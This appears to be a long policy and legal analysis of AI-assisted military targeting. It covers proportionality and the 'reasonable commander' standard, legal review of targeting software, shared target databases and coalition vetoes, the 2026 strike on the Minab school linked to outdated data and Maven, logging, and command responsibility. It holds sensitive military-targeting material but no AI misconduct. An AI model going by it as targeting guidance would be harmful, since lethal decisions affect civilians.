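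A junior analyst may be the one who notices a bus near the target, while the authority to strike belongs to a division commander. If the analyst needs the commander's permission to stop the attack, the weapon may hit before the call goes through. The authority to stop a strike should therefore extend further down the chain of command than the authority to order one. Crews also need to know the last moment at which they can stop or divert the weapon, which for an ordinary artillery shell is before firing.

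### The reasonable commander

Under the law, a commander's decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time, even if the result is terrible. Trabucco and Larsen trace this standard to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general, at Nuremberg. The tribunal held that his destruction of property was not criminal, because he had acted on his judgement of the information he had.

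The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test in the *Galić* case in 2003. It asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander therefore can't defend a strike just by showing that he didn't know about the civilians. If a report of families in the building was unread in the targeting software, a court could ask whether a reasonable commander would have had someone look for it.

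In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that AI support strains this standard. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh unlike things in a particular context, and she fears that software will turn this into a calculation. An early estimate can anchor the commander's judgement. If the first figure is four deaths and new information suggests eight, the commander may settle on five. Staff facing a long list may skip verification. Commanders who usually follow recommendations may lose the skill to judge without them, and may assume that the software has already considered everything relevant. In a later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025), she warns that over-reliance on computer models could normalise civilian harm.

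Anchoring is a plausible danger, but a human analyst's estimate could have the same effect. Dorsey acknowledges that armed forces were already turning these judgements into numbers, and argues that AI makes the problem worse through speed and scale. Her paper doesn't measure these effects on commanders, and the experiments with soldiers and cadets gave mixed results on automation bias. She also overstates one point by describing AI as deterministic processing that leaves no room for uncertainty. As the ICRC notes, machine-learning systems work with probabilities. A screen that shows a single number may omit uncertainty that the software could have displayed.

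The main reply to Dorsey is that better information raises the standard of what is reasonable. Trabucco and Larsen expect people to demand more certainty from commanders as AI becomes more accurate. A strike based on one blurred photograph may have been reasonable when nothing else was available, but it is harder to defend if the commander could have checked live video and recent images within a minute. They also see a risk that commanders will become too cautious and that legal advisers will duplicate each other's work.

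Supporters claim that these tools improve compliance with the law. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts this claim with reports from Gaza, which suggest that faster targeting can encourage reliance on unverified output and increase unlawful harm.

Dorsey and her critics could both be right. A tool may increase what the law requires of a commander even though it makes him less likely to question what he sees. The critics also assume that the extra information is accurate and that the commander has time to use it. Adding data sources makes a system more likely to contain a warning about civilians, but it may also make that warning harder to find.

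### Scores that nobody can examine

Commanders already rely on sources whose inner workings they can't inspect, such as a radar or an informant's memory. They can still ask how often the source has been right and whether another source agrees, and they can ask the same about an AI score. If a detector has been right in 90% of recent local cases and a radio intercept supports its score, relying on that score may be reasonable even though nobody can explain it.

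Relying on a score is much harder to justify if nobody knows the detector's record. Even if the score were high, the commander would have no good basis for assessing reliability, the second of Sari's tasks.

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs, and to disregard them when appropriate. Staff in a busy headquarters will not fully understand a neural network, but they can challenge its outputs if they have the original image, a second source and enough time. Trabucco and Larsen recommend telling commanders how a system was trained and tested. They also argue that a commander with reasonable doubts about its reliability must stop using it, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. A brigade officer may hesitate to defy such an order, so the order should specify who can suspend the system and how.

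### Could ignoring a useful tool break the law?

A commander who refuses to use an available tool may also fail to do everything feasible. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for war-crimes prosecutors concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

A brigade may have a reliable program that can search for nearby schools and homes in 30 seconds. If it bombs the edge of a town without running the program, and has no urgent reason for skipping it, it will struggle to show that it took every feasible precaution. The argument for requiring a program's use is weaker if the program is untested, because it might give staff false reassurance. The argument is weaker still for software that only finds more targets, because precautions exist to protect civilians.

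### What the legal adviser sees

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. The adviser's opinion does not relieve the commander of the decision.

Under NATO doctrine for deliberate targeting, the adviser is involved while staff are still developing the target. The adviser might ask who uses the warehouse and when anyone last saw ammunition go in. Staff can then send a drone or look for another source before they submit the target for validation. The adviser can ask whether anything has changed when the target goes to the commander for final approval.

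Dynamic targeting may leave time for only one conversation. The adviser can agree with the staff in advance on a list of facts that would make a type of strike lawful. If a launcher then appears, the adviser can check the facts against that list instead of starting from first principles.

Trabucco and Larsen describe an Israeli "targeting room" that reviewed Gospel's recommendations. It included a legal adviser, intelligence and operations officers, an air force engineer and a munitions expert. They cite a press report that Gospel can produce 200 targets in ten days, or 20 a day. One legal adviser working eight hours could spend 24 minutes on each. At the 100 targets a day that Kochavi described, the adviser would have less than five minutes for each.

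Having time to review a strike is of limited use if the legal adviser sees only the system's summary. Suppose it reads: "Rocket launcher, 0.9, no civilians within 100 metres." The adviser can confirm that a launcher is a military objective and that nothing in the summary gives reason to expect excessive harm. That advice might still be wrong about the actual vehicle, because the summary omits that a tarpaulin covers half of it and that nobody searched beyond 100 metres. The commander may nevertheless take the adviser's approval as evidence that someone has checked the facts.

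The adviser should see the details that the targeting officer receives and know how far the staff searched for civilians, but does not have to reanalyse every image. If this information leaves doubt about what might change, the adviser can make the advice conditional, so that the crew knows what should make them stop. For example, the strike might be lawful only while a drone has the launcher in view and shows nobody within 200 metres.

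### Weapon reviews under Article 36

States also have to make a legal check long before any particular strike. Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that is studying, developing, buying or adopting a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon is not bound by Article 36 but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

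A munition such as the Harpy clearly counts as a weapon, but there is no agreement on whether software that only recommends targets does too. Trabucco and Larsen describe the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska's case for reviewing some of these systems. She asks whether a system could make it harder for the state to obey the law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it provides intelligence that commanders can act on, and whether it is both meant and able to contribute to harm on the battlefield.

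A weather map would probably not meet these criteria. Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, would meet all four. Maven is a harder case because it both shows where friendly units are and proposes strikes, so lawyers might have to review only some of its functions.

Trabucco and Larsen reply that armed forces already test new software extensively when they buy it, and could add a legal review designed for AI that is not a weapon. They concede that a system without an Article 36 review may receive less legal scrutiny, and that the public can't see much of the buying process. Lugo and Davis also found gaps in American buying guidance, which is another reason for caution. Technical tests could also show that Gospel finds buildings quickly without showing whether a legal adviser can properly review 100 of them in a day.

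Treating every such system as a weapon could delay corrections that would protect civilians if developers retrain a model each month and each version needs a full review. A state could avoid much of the argument over what counts as a weapon by requiring a legal review of any software that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm. It could then repeat the relevant parts of the review when a new version behaves differently in tests, when the force uses the system somewhere new, or when the system makes more recommendations than the original reviewers assumed.

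## Acting on shared information

Crews often strike targets that someone else found. An analyst at an intelligence agency may have identified a target building years earlier, or a partner's drone may have filmed it the week before. The commander who approves the strike still has a duty to verify the target, but usually works from a database entry without seeing the evidence behind it.

### What a shared picture has to carry

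A shared operational picture is a map and its underlying records, which several headquarters use at once. It shows friendly units, suspected enemy positions and protected sites. Users can see what other headquarters have found without telephoning them, but one headquarters' mistakes also spread to the others.

Thousands of people may need to read the shared picture, but far fewer should be able to change it. If any brigade could edit any entry, one officer's guess might replace an agency's careful assessment. But a soldier who saw children walking into a building listed as a barracks could not correct the record if only a distant agency could edit it. A force can avoid both problems by letting any user attach a warning that puts the target on hold, while allowing only a named post to remove the warning.

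An entry for the ammunition warehouse in the earlier example might carry these details:

| Detail | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ammunition on the ground floor | Treating every part of the building as military |
| Outline | The four corners of the warehouse | Missing an overlap with a protected site |
| Original source | Drone video, with its report number | Counting one video as two sightings |
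| Time of observation | 3 March, 06:10 | Taking an old sighting for a new one |
| Classification | Secret, releasable to two named allies | Withholding the file from the crew that needs it |
| Owner | The division's intelligence cell | Leaving users with nobody to ask |

The time of observation is easy to lose. If staff copy an old file into a new system, the record may show only the copy date, and a sighting from years ago will look recent.

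NATO members grade intelligence reports with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the claim. A doubtful report from a usually reliable source gets B4. Grading the two separately prevents a source's good reputation from raising the credibility grade of a doubtful claim. An AI detector's confidence score fits neither scale, so a force has to decide how to display it.

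Correcting the main record of a target does not correct the copies that units have saved to laptops, pasted into briefing slides or loaded into weapons as coordinates. If ten posts each hold a copy, and each has an independent 95% chance of applying a correction before the strike, the chance that all ten copies are right is only about 60%. It is safer to require the firing unit to compare its copy with the main record just before launch. A unit without a radio link cannot do this, so its copy needs an expiry time after which the unit may not use it.

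Rankings and summaries that software builds from an entry are also copies of it. After the entry is corrected, these outputs stay wrong until someone runs the software again, so each should name the entries it used.

### What disappears when agencies protect their sources

Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report for readers who are not allowed to know where the information came from. On American documents, the marking NOFORN prohibits release to all foreigners, while REL TO is followed by a list of the countries that may receive the document.

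Suppose an informant tells an agency that a warehouse holds ammunition, and the agency's report to an ally attributes this to "a reliable source". The ally can't tell that the source is one man, that he last visited the warehouse in the autumn or that he has a feud with the owner. If the ally's own intelligence service also pays him, its staff may think two sources agree.

The agency could tell its ally more without exposing the source. It could state when he last saw the place, use a code that shows when two reports have the same origin, and name an officer who will answer yes-or-no questions. The code carries some risk, because a reader with enough reports might work out who the source is. If the agency won't say whether two reports are independent, the ally should count them as one.

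### Records that disagree

Suppose a division learns on Tuesday that families have moved into the warehouse, and withdraws its approval. A brigade that lost its data link on Monday still has the approved file. Secrecy can have the same effect, because a warning on a top-secret network may never appear on the crew's less secret network.

No-strike lists can fail to match for more mundane reasons. One ally may record a school as a point at its gate, while another records the target as a point in the middle of the building, 80 metres from the gate. A search within 50 metres of the target would not find the school. Searching by name can also fail. News organisations have spelled the name of the school at Minab as Shajareh Tayyebeh, Shajarah Tayyebeh and Shajra Tayba, and a search for one exact spelling would miss the other two.

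Allies could compare the outlines of places instead of their names or map points, and treat a place as protected if any member lists it. Some entries will be out of date, and the enemy may have moved into a closed school, so staff also need a quick way to challenge a listing.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during Saturday-morning classes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the two-storey building and its grounds.

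The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2018, a commercial satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

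There is no final death toll. Minab's prosecutor put it at 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

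Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day. The mission attributed 22 of those deaths to the strike on Lamerd, for which US Central Command denies responsibility, which leaves 156 for Minab.

Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168, and a UN expert told the Human Rights Council that at least 175 people had died. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers, but the 168 is probably the state media's total death toll, misreported as the number of students. The figures of 156 and 157 are more credible because they came later and the prosecutor's count gives a number for each group of victims. However, they may not be independent of each other, and the prosecutor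 works for a government at war with the United States.

In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted the journalist Banafsheh Zand, who pointed out that every figure then came from the Iranian authorities. She also asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. Her caution about the figures was reasonable at the time, but the presence of boys is weak evidence that the figures were invented. Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* reports that the UN mission also found that both girls and boys had died.

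### How old the target data were

ARY News, relaying the New York Times, reported in March that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Los Angeles Times' later article *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) explains how the data stayed outdated. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

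That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. The problem extended beyond Iran. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the image dated from about 2019, after the wall had gone up and the play markings were visible from space, so its age does not fully explain the error. The image may have been less clear than the commercial one, or the person who looked at it may have checked the coordinates but not whether the building was still military. A rule requiring newer images would have helped only if someone had also compared them with the label.

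### What investigators have found

The Pentagon has not published its investigation into the Iran school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered it in March, and the Air Force general he appointed from outside the command submitted his findings in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

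Unnamed officials involved in the investigation described a series of smaller failures to the press. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school site, partly because Hegseth had cut most of their staff and partly because planners had not involved them. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.

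These accounts are detailed and consistent with each other. But the two Los Angeles Times articles, and those by The Straits Times, The Decoder and DeCamp, rely largely on Bloomberg's reporting from unnamed officials, so they do not count as five independent confirmations.

The UN mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base. It also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

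The finding about the aimpoint is consistent with the officials' account. If the database still listed the building as a naval facility, a missile aimed at that facility would hit the school. Aiming at a building in the mistaken belief that it is military is different from choosing to attack a school. The finding about verification concerns whether the attackers took enough care to check that belief.

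The mission is not a court, and its report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, but in the statements quoted by Gulf News they attacked the Human Rights Council and the Iranian government without addressing the evidence about the building. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although ARY News reported in March that the Pentagon had. The closest thing to an official admission is Cooper's remark on 19 May, quoted by Shalev, that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

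Other sources contain accusations rather than findings. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called for a war-crimes investigation because the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from Russian state media, reports Iran's claim that it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. A lawsuit does not show that its allegations are true, but a court could compel the release of evidence.

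### Whether AI played a part

No published official finding establishes that AI caused the strike. The unnamed officials made the narrower claim that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. The record that described the school as a Guard facility was already wrong when staff put it into Maven. The officials said the school was later among the recommended targets for the first day, which leaves open whether the software or people recommended it.

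Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff also expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson told reporters that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The software may have met its contract requirements while staff believed it was performing a check that nobody had asked Palantir to build.

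The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but those reports do not show that it suggested the school. Present evidence supports old data and weak human checks as causes more strongly than any error by an AI model. Over-reliance on Maven is a plausible but unpublished finding.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks will have limited use if they rely only on the database that contained the original mistake.

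### Checking targets against public maps

Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any conflict. The school at Minab operated openly, so this check might well have caught it. The reviews would also take little time. If the software flagged 3% of 1,000 targets and each flag took ten minutes to review, one analyst could do the work in five hours.

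A match with a civilian site on a map should put the target on hold, but the lack of a match should not clear it, because maps omit many small clinics, village schools and recent shelters. An enemy could label a barracks as a school on a map that the public can edit, so the analyst would need to check a recent image before deciding whether to drop the target or lift the hold.

Secrecy creates another difficulty, because a force that sent its target coordinates to a map company before an attack would reveal its plans. It would instead have to download the maps and run the comparison on its own computers, and someone would have to keep that copy up to date.

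### National caveats and vetoes

When allies fight together, each government keeps some control over its own forces. A national caveat restricts how the coalition's commander may use them. In the campaign against Islamic State, for example, British aircraft bombed targets only in Iraq until Parliament approved strikes in Syria in December 2015. Coalition planners had to know which side of the border a target was on before they could offer it to a British crew.

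Governments also post a national representative, often called a red card holder, to the coalition's operations centre. This officer can refuse a strike that would use the country's aircraft, weapons or bases. A refusal usually stops only that country's participation, and the coalition may give the target to another ally. The shared picture should therefore record the reason for the refusal, so that the next crew knows if, for example, the building might be a school.

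An officer's use of the veto depends on the information available to that officer. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives stored there blew up and killed dozens of civilians. A Dutch representative had the power to refuse the strike. In 2025 a Dutch commission of inquiry concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on information from its American partner.

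Treaties can also make the same strike lawful for one ally and unlawful for another. Britain and Australia have joined the ban on cluster munitions, but the United States has not, so a British or Australian crew cannot lawfully carry out an American plan that depends on these weapons. Most NATO members have ratified Additional Protocol I, while the United States and Turkey have not.

Allies may disagree about what counts as a military objective. The United States accepts some attacks on economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil sold to fund its army, but many of its allies reject such a broad definition. An analyst who labels a group of oil tankers a "military objective" in a file should therefore state whose definition they applied.

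### Ninety seconds to approve a partner's target

An article on The Cove describes an Australian officer who receives a target recommended by a partner's AI model with a confidence of 0.94. A partner's intelligence cell has watched the target for 16 hours, but the officer has never met anyone in the cell. There are 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the Australian legal officer's advice. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

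In the story, the legal officer gives an answer, the commander asks the partner's analysts an improvised question, and the strike goes ahead without harming civilians. The legal officer thinks about it for six months. The article argues that the commander was lucky, because Australia had provided no procedure for the situation and the next person might invent a worse one.

Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires military AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have controls proportionate to the risk. The Cove's article argues that neither the policy nor published targeting doctrine gives commanders an operational standard for acting on an AI recommendation. This criticism applies to what Australia has published, and a classified order could fill the gap for a particular deployment. But an officer who learns the standard only on arriving in theatre will have had little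 chance to practise it.

The article suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and the data's origin, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising the strike. The legal officer would then ask five questions, including whether the force can verify the target without the AI and whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike regardless of the partner's standard. A 30-second window would allow six seconds for each question and its answer.

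The script would work better if staff answered most of the questions earlier. The target had been on the partner's list since the previous shift, so an Australian analyst could have looked at the evidence hours before the commander had to decide. Australian lawyers could have settled which standard applied before the deployment began. That would leave the final 90 seconds for checking whether anything had changed. If nobody had done this work, and the target was not about to attack anyone, the commander could refuse.

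### What NATO's use of Maven changes

In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. With a common platform, a national representative could open the image behind a target instead of relying on an ally's written summary. Staff could also correct an entry once instead of asking a dozen countries to change their own files.

A wrong entry in a shared record could reach every ally at once. If officers from ten countries approve the entry after reading the same record, their approvals are not ten independent checks. Allies might keep some independence by maintaining their own no-strike lists and having one country's analysts examine a sample of another's targets.

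Users of a common platform would still not all see the same evidence. If an American officer can open a secret intercept and a Norwegian officer cannot, the platform should notify the Norwegian officer that something is missing. Otherwise both may think they have each reviewed the full file.

A tool's settings could also impose one country's standards on others. According to The Cove's article, Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard a partner has built into its tool. A NATO headquarters could guard against this by marking each recommendation with the countries whose rules it satisfies and blocking weapons that a particular ally has banned. A country that buys the platform keeps its caveats and remains responsible for strikes by its own forces.

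### When a state answers for helping an ally

A country is responsible for a strike its aircraft carry out, even if an ally supplied the target. A different rule applies when the ally carries out the strike and the country provides only information, fuel or a base.

Under Article 16 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if it acted alone. The articles were written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend its help to facilitate the act, though some lawyers think it is enough to know that the help will be used unlawfully.

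| What the assisting state does | Probable result under Article 16 |
|---|---|
| Supplies an old file in good faith, expecting the ally to verify it | Not responsible, because it does not know of an unlawful strike |
| Supplies coordinates knowing that the ally plans to attack a working school with no military use | Responsible if the ally carries out the attack |
| Keeps supplying files after credible reports that the ally does not check them | Disputed, and dependent on how much it knew about the later strikes |

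The second condition matters when allies have joined different treaties. If an American crew uses a cluster bomb against a lawful target without excessive civilian harm, the United States has not acted unlawfully, because it never joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. Britain is therefore not assisting an unlawful act under Article 16. Britain could still break its own commitment under the treaty not to help anyone use these weapons, although the treaty allows members to take part in joint operations with non-members.

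The Geneva Conventions also require all states to "ensure respect" for them. Many lawyers, and the ICRC, read this as a duty to use influence over an ally that breaks the rules, while the United States takes a narrower view. On the broader reading, a country may have to act even when its help does not meet the test in Article 16. It could require the ally to confirm the age of each file, ask for the results of strikes that used its information, and stop sharing if the ally refuses.

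An ally that gave target files to Central Command before 28 February could reasonably say it did not know how badly the checks might fail. Since the UN mission's report, that ally has had reason to ask, before sending more files, what Central Command has changed.

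## Records, investigation and responsibility after a strike

After a strike goes wrong, an investigator has to find out what each person knew beforehand and who could have stopped it. Memories fade and people protect themselves, so the answer depends mostly on records from the time.

### What to record

Suppose a division strikes the half-covered vehicle near the warehouse, and it turns out to be a lorry delivering food. The driver and his brother die. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need at least these records:

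| Record | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Detector version 4.2, installed on 1 March, with a cut-off of 0.7 | Had anyone tested this version here? |
| Inputs | The original video, and the database entries as they stood at that moment | Was the evidence old or wrong? |
| Output | "Rocket launcher" at 0.9, "lorry" at 0.06 | How much doubt was there in the result? |
| Display | The commander had one line on screen for 70 seconds and did not open the video | Who could have noticed the tarpaulin? |
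| Changes | An analyst moved the aimpoint 12 metres at 14:02 | Did an edit introduce the mistake? |
| Objections | The analyst wrote "half covered, not sure" at 14:03 | Did the warning reach the commander? |
| Approval | The division commander at 14:09, after legal advice | Did the right post decide? |

The display record can show that a file was open, but not that anyone read it. But if nobody opened the video, nobody at that headquarters checked it.

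The computers' clocks also need to be synchronized. If the analyst's clock was seven minutes slow, the warning logged at 14:03 came at 14:10, a minute after the commander approved the strike, so the commander could not have seen it beforehand.

Lack of storage space is a poor reason for not keeping the evidence. Ten minutes of video at five megabits per second takes up 375 megabytes, so the video from a day with 1,000 targets, at ten minutes each, would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The force should also keep the files on rejected targets, since an investigator can't judge one approval without knowing how often the same reviewer rejected targets.

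Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. One common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later deleted an analyst's warning, the codes after it would no longer match. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so an office outside the command should hold copies.

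Official policy offers little detail on any of this. Traceability is one of the Pentagon's five AI principles from 2020, but *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a requirement to train personnel in the necessary skills and methods. That requirement does not specify which files a headquarters should save.

### Why a replay may fail

Software with fixed rules is easy to replay. A search for schools within 100 metres of a point returns the same schools each time if the database has not changed.

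Detectors and language models are harder to rerun with the same result. The developer may have replaced the model since the strike, and a supplier that runs the model on its own servers may not have kept the old version. The live feeds will have changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different recommendation. Even with the randomness switched off, chips that split a calculation among many processors may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences occasionally change the output.

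Even a perfect replay would not explain the mistake. It might confirm that the detector gave the lorry a score of 0.9, but that score comes from millions of numerical weights, and no single line of code contains the error. Asking a language model why it recommended a strike also helps little, because its answer is new text that may not describe how it produced the recommendation.

Investigators can still test how the system behaves. They could edit the tarpaulin out of the image and see whether the score changes. They could check how often the detector was right about other half-covered vehicles with similar scores. With a language model, they could ask the same question many times and count how often it recommends a strike.

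Investigators can examine the human part of the decision without a replay, because the records would show whether anyone had tested the new version, what happened to the analyst's note and how many other strikes the commander was handling. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI systems can leave a better record of the information people considered. The systems can do this only if the force has switched on logging and kept the logs.

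### Command responsibility

A commander who orders a crime is liable for the order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be liable for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes. After the Second World War, an American military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Under modern law, a prosecutor generally has to prove that people under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish them.

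Courts apply different tests to decide whether a commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes that he did not know about. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, the test is whether a military commander "should have known" in the circumstances. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether he "had reason to know", and its judges required that some alarming information had been available to him, even if he had not read it. A commander whose inbox held unread complaints about dead civilians could be held responsible under either test. If he had never set up any way for complaints to reach him, the prosecutor would have a stronger case under the Rome Statute.

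Both tests concern knowledge of crimes. A software fault is not a crime, and an honest mistake usually is not one either. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who approved the strike on the lorry after a reasonable check has probably committed no crime. If so, his superior had no crime to prevent or punish, even if the detector was badly flawed.

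Repeated errors can change this. Suppose investigators report to the division that ten of its last 30 "launchers" were civilian lorries, and its officers go on approving the same kind of flag without checking. They now know they are likely to kill civilians, and a court might call their approvals reckless. A commander who had read the report and done nothing could be liable for failing to stop them. If he had ordered them to continue, he could be liable for the order.

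### Crime, discipline and the state

A single strike can raise three separate questions of responsibility:

| | Who answers | What has to be proved | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | An individual | A crime, including the required state of mind | Prison |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A breach of duty or orders, sometimes through carelessness alone | Reprimand or loss of command |
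| State responsibility | The government | A breach of international law by its forces | Apology or compensation |

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. The military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because they did not mean to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Some human-rights lawyers objected that recklessness can be enough for a war crime.

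A state can break the law even if none of its officers has committed a crime. If a warning fails to pass between two unconnected databases, as happened before the strike on the school at Minab, each officer may have acted reasonably on the information available to him even though the state failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. State responsibility therefore fits many software and data errors better than criminal law, but it is hard to enforce. Families can rarely bring such a claim to court, and governments often pay them without admitting fault.

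### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some critics of military AI argue that it creates a responsibility gap, in which people are wrongly killed and nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. When a person approves the strike, critics claim that responsibility is spread among several people, each with a partial excuse that shifts blame to somebody else. The developer sold a tool that only gave advice, the analyst recorded a doubt and approved nothing, and the commander relied on trained staff and a system that his own headquarters had issued.

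Filler, writing for a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, replies that any such gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He holds developers responsible for foreseeable design limits, operators for judging the situation, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. He bases this on the example of a ship's captain, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep, because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. He acknowledges that senior leaders may plead ignorance and let operators who had little power to intervene take the blame.

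His reply works well for one version of the lorry case. Suppose the developer's test report warned that the detector did badly on half-covered vehicles, nobody at the division read it, and the target file had nowhere to record the analyst's doubt. The commander approved the strike in good faith. An investigator could still name the officer who accepted the detector without reading the report and the one who designed the file. A criminal conviction is unlikely, but discipline would be reasonable.

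In a second version, everyone is careful. The detector has been right in 95% of recent local cases, the image looks clear, and a radio intercept seems to confirm the target because an army transmitter happens to be parked beside the lorry. There may be no bad institutional choice behind the strike. The commander still has to explain it, and the government can compensate the family, but punishing somebody would be unjust. A human analyst's honest mistake could also leave nobody who deserves punishment, so AI did not create this gap.

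The claim about dispersal is most persuasive when several people each fall slightly short. The developer tested 40 covered vehicles when 400 would have been prudent, the analyst shortened her note, the legal adviser did not ask about the image and the commander took 70 seconds. Each lapse may not be serious enough to discipline anyone, but together they caused two men's deaths. AI adds contributors to the decision, some of whom work for companies and are not subject to military discipline.

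Filler could say that the institution chose this arrangement, and he would probably be right, but an institution cannot be relieved of command. A force could narrow the gap in responsibility by naming one officer in advance who answers for the whole system and has the power to suspend it. This would also serve the requirement in NSPM-11 that AI respect the chain of command. Filler would go further and deny authority over a system to any commander who cannot explain when and why it is reliable. A fairer test would be whether the commander knows the system's recent local record and its known weaknesses.

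### The American civilian-harm programme

Assigning responsibility also requires people whose job is to investigate. In 2022, after press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Its reforms, which Just Security calls unprecedented, included teams at the theatre commands to study the civilian environment around operations and assess reports of harm, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. A shared data platform was to hold incident reports in a standard form.

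DoD OIG (2026), a May review by the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General, found that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. In February 2025, it had mostly completed seven and partly completed four, although an appendix lists six and five. Slow hiring caused some of the delay. The steering committee of senior officials also took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for each of the 133 actions.

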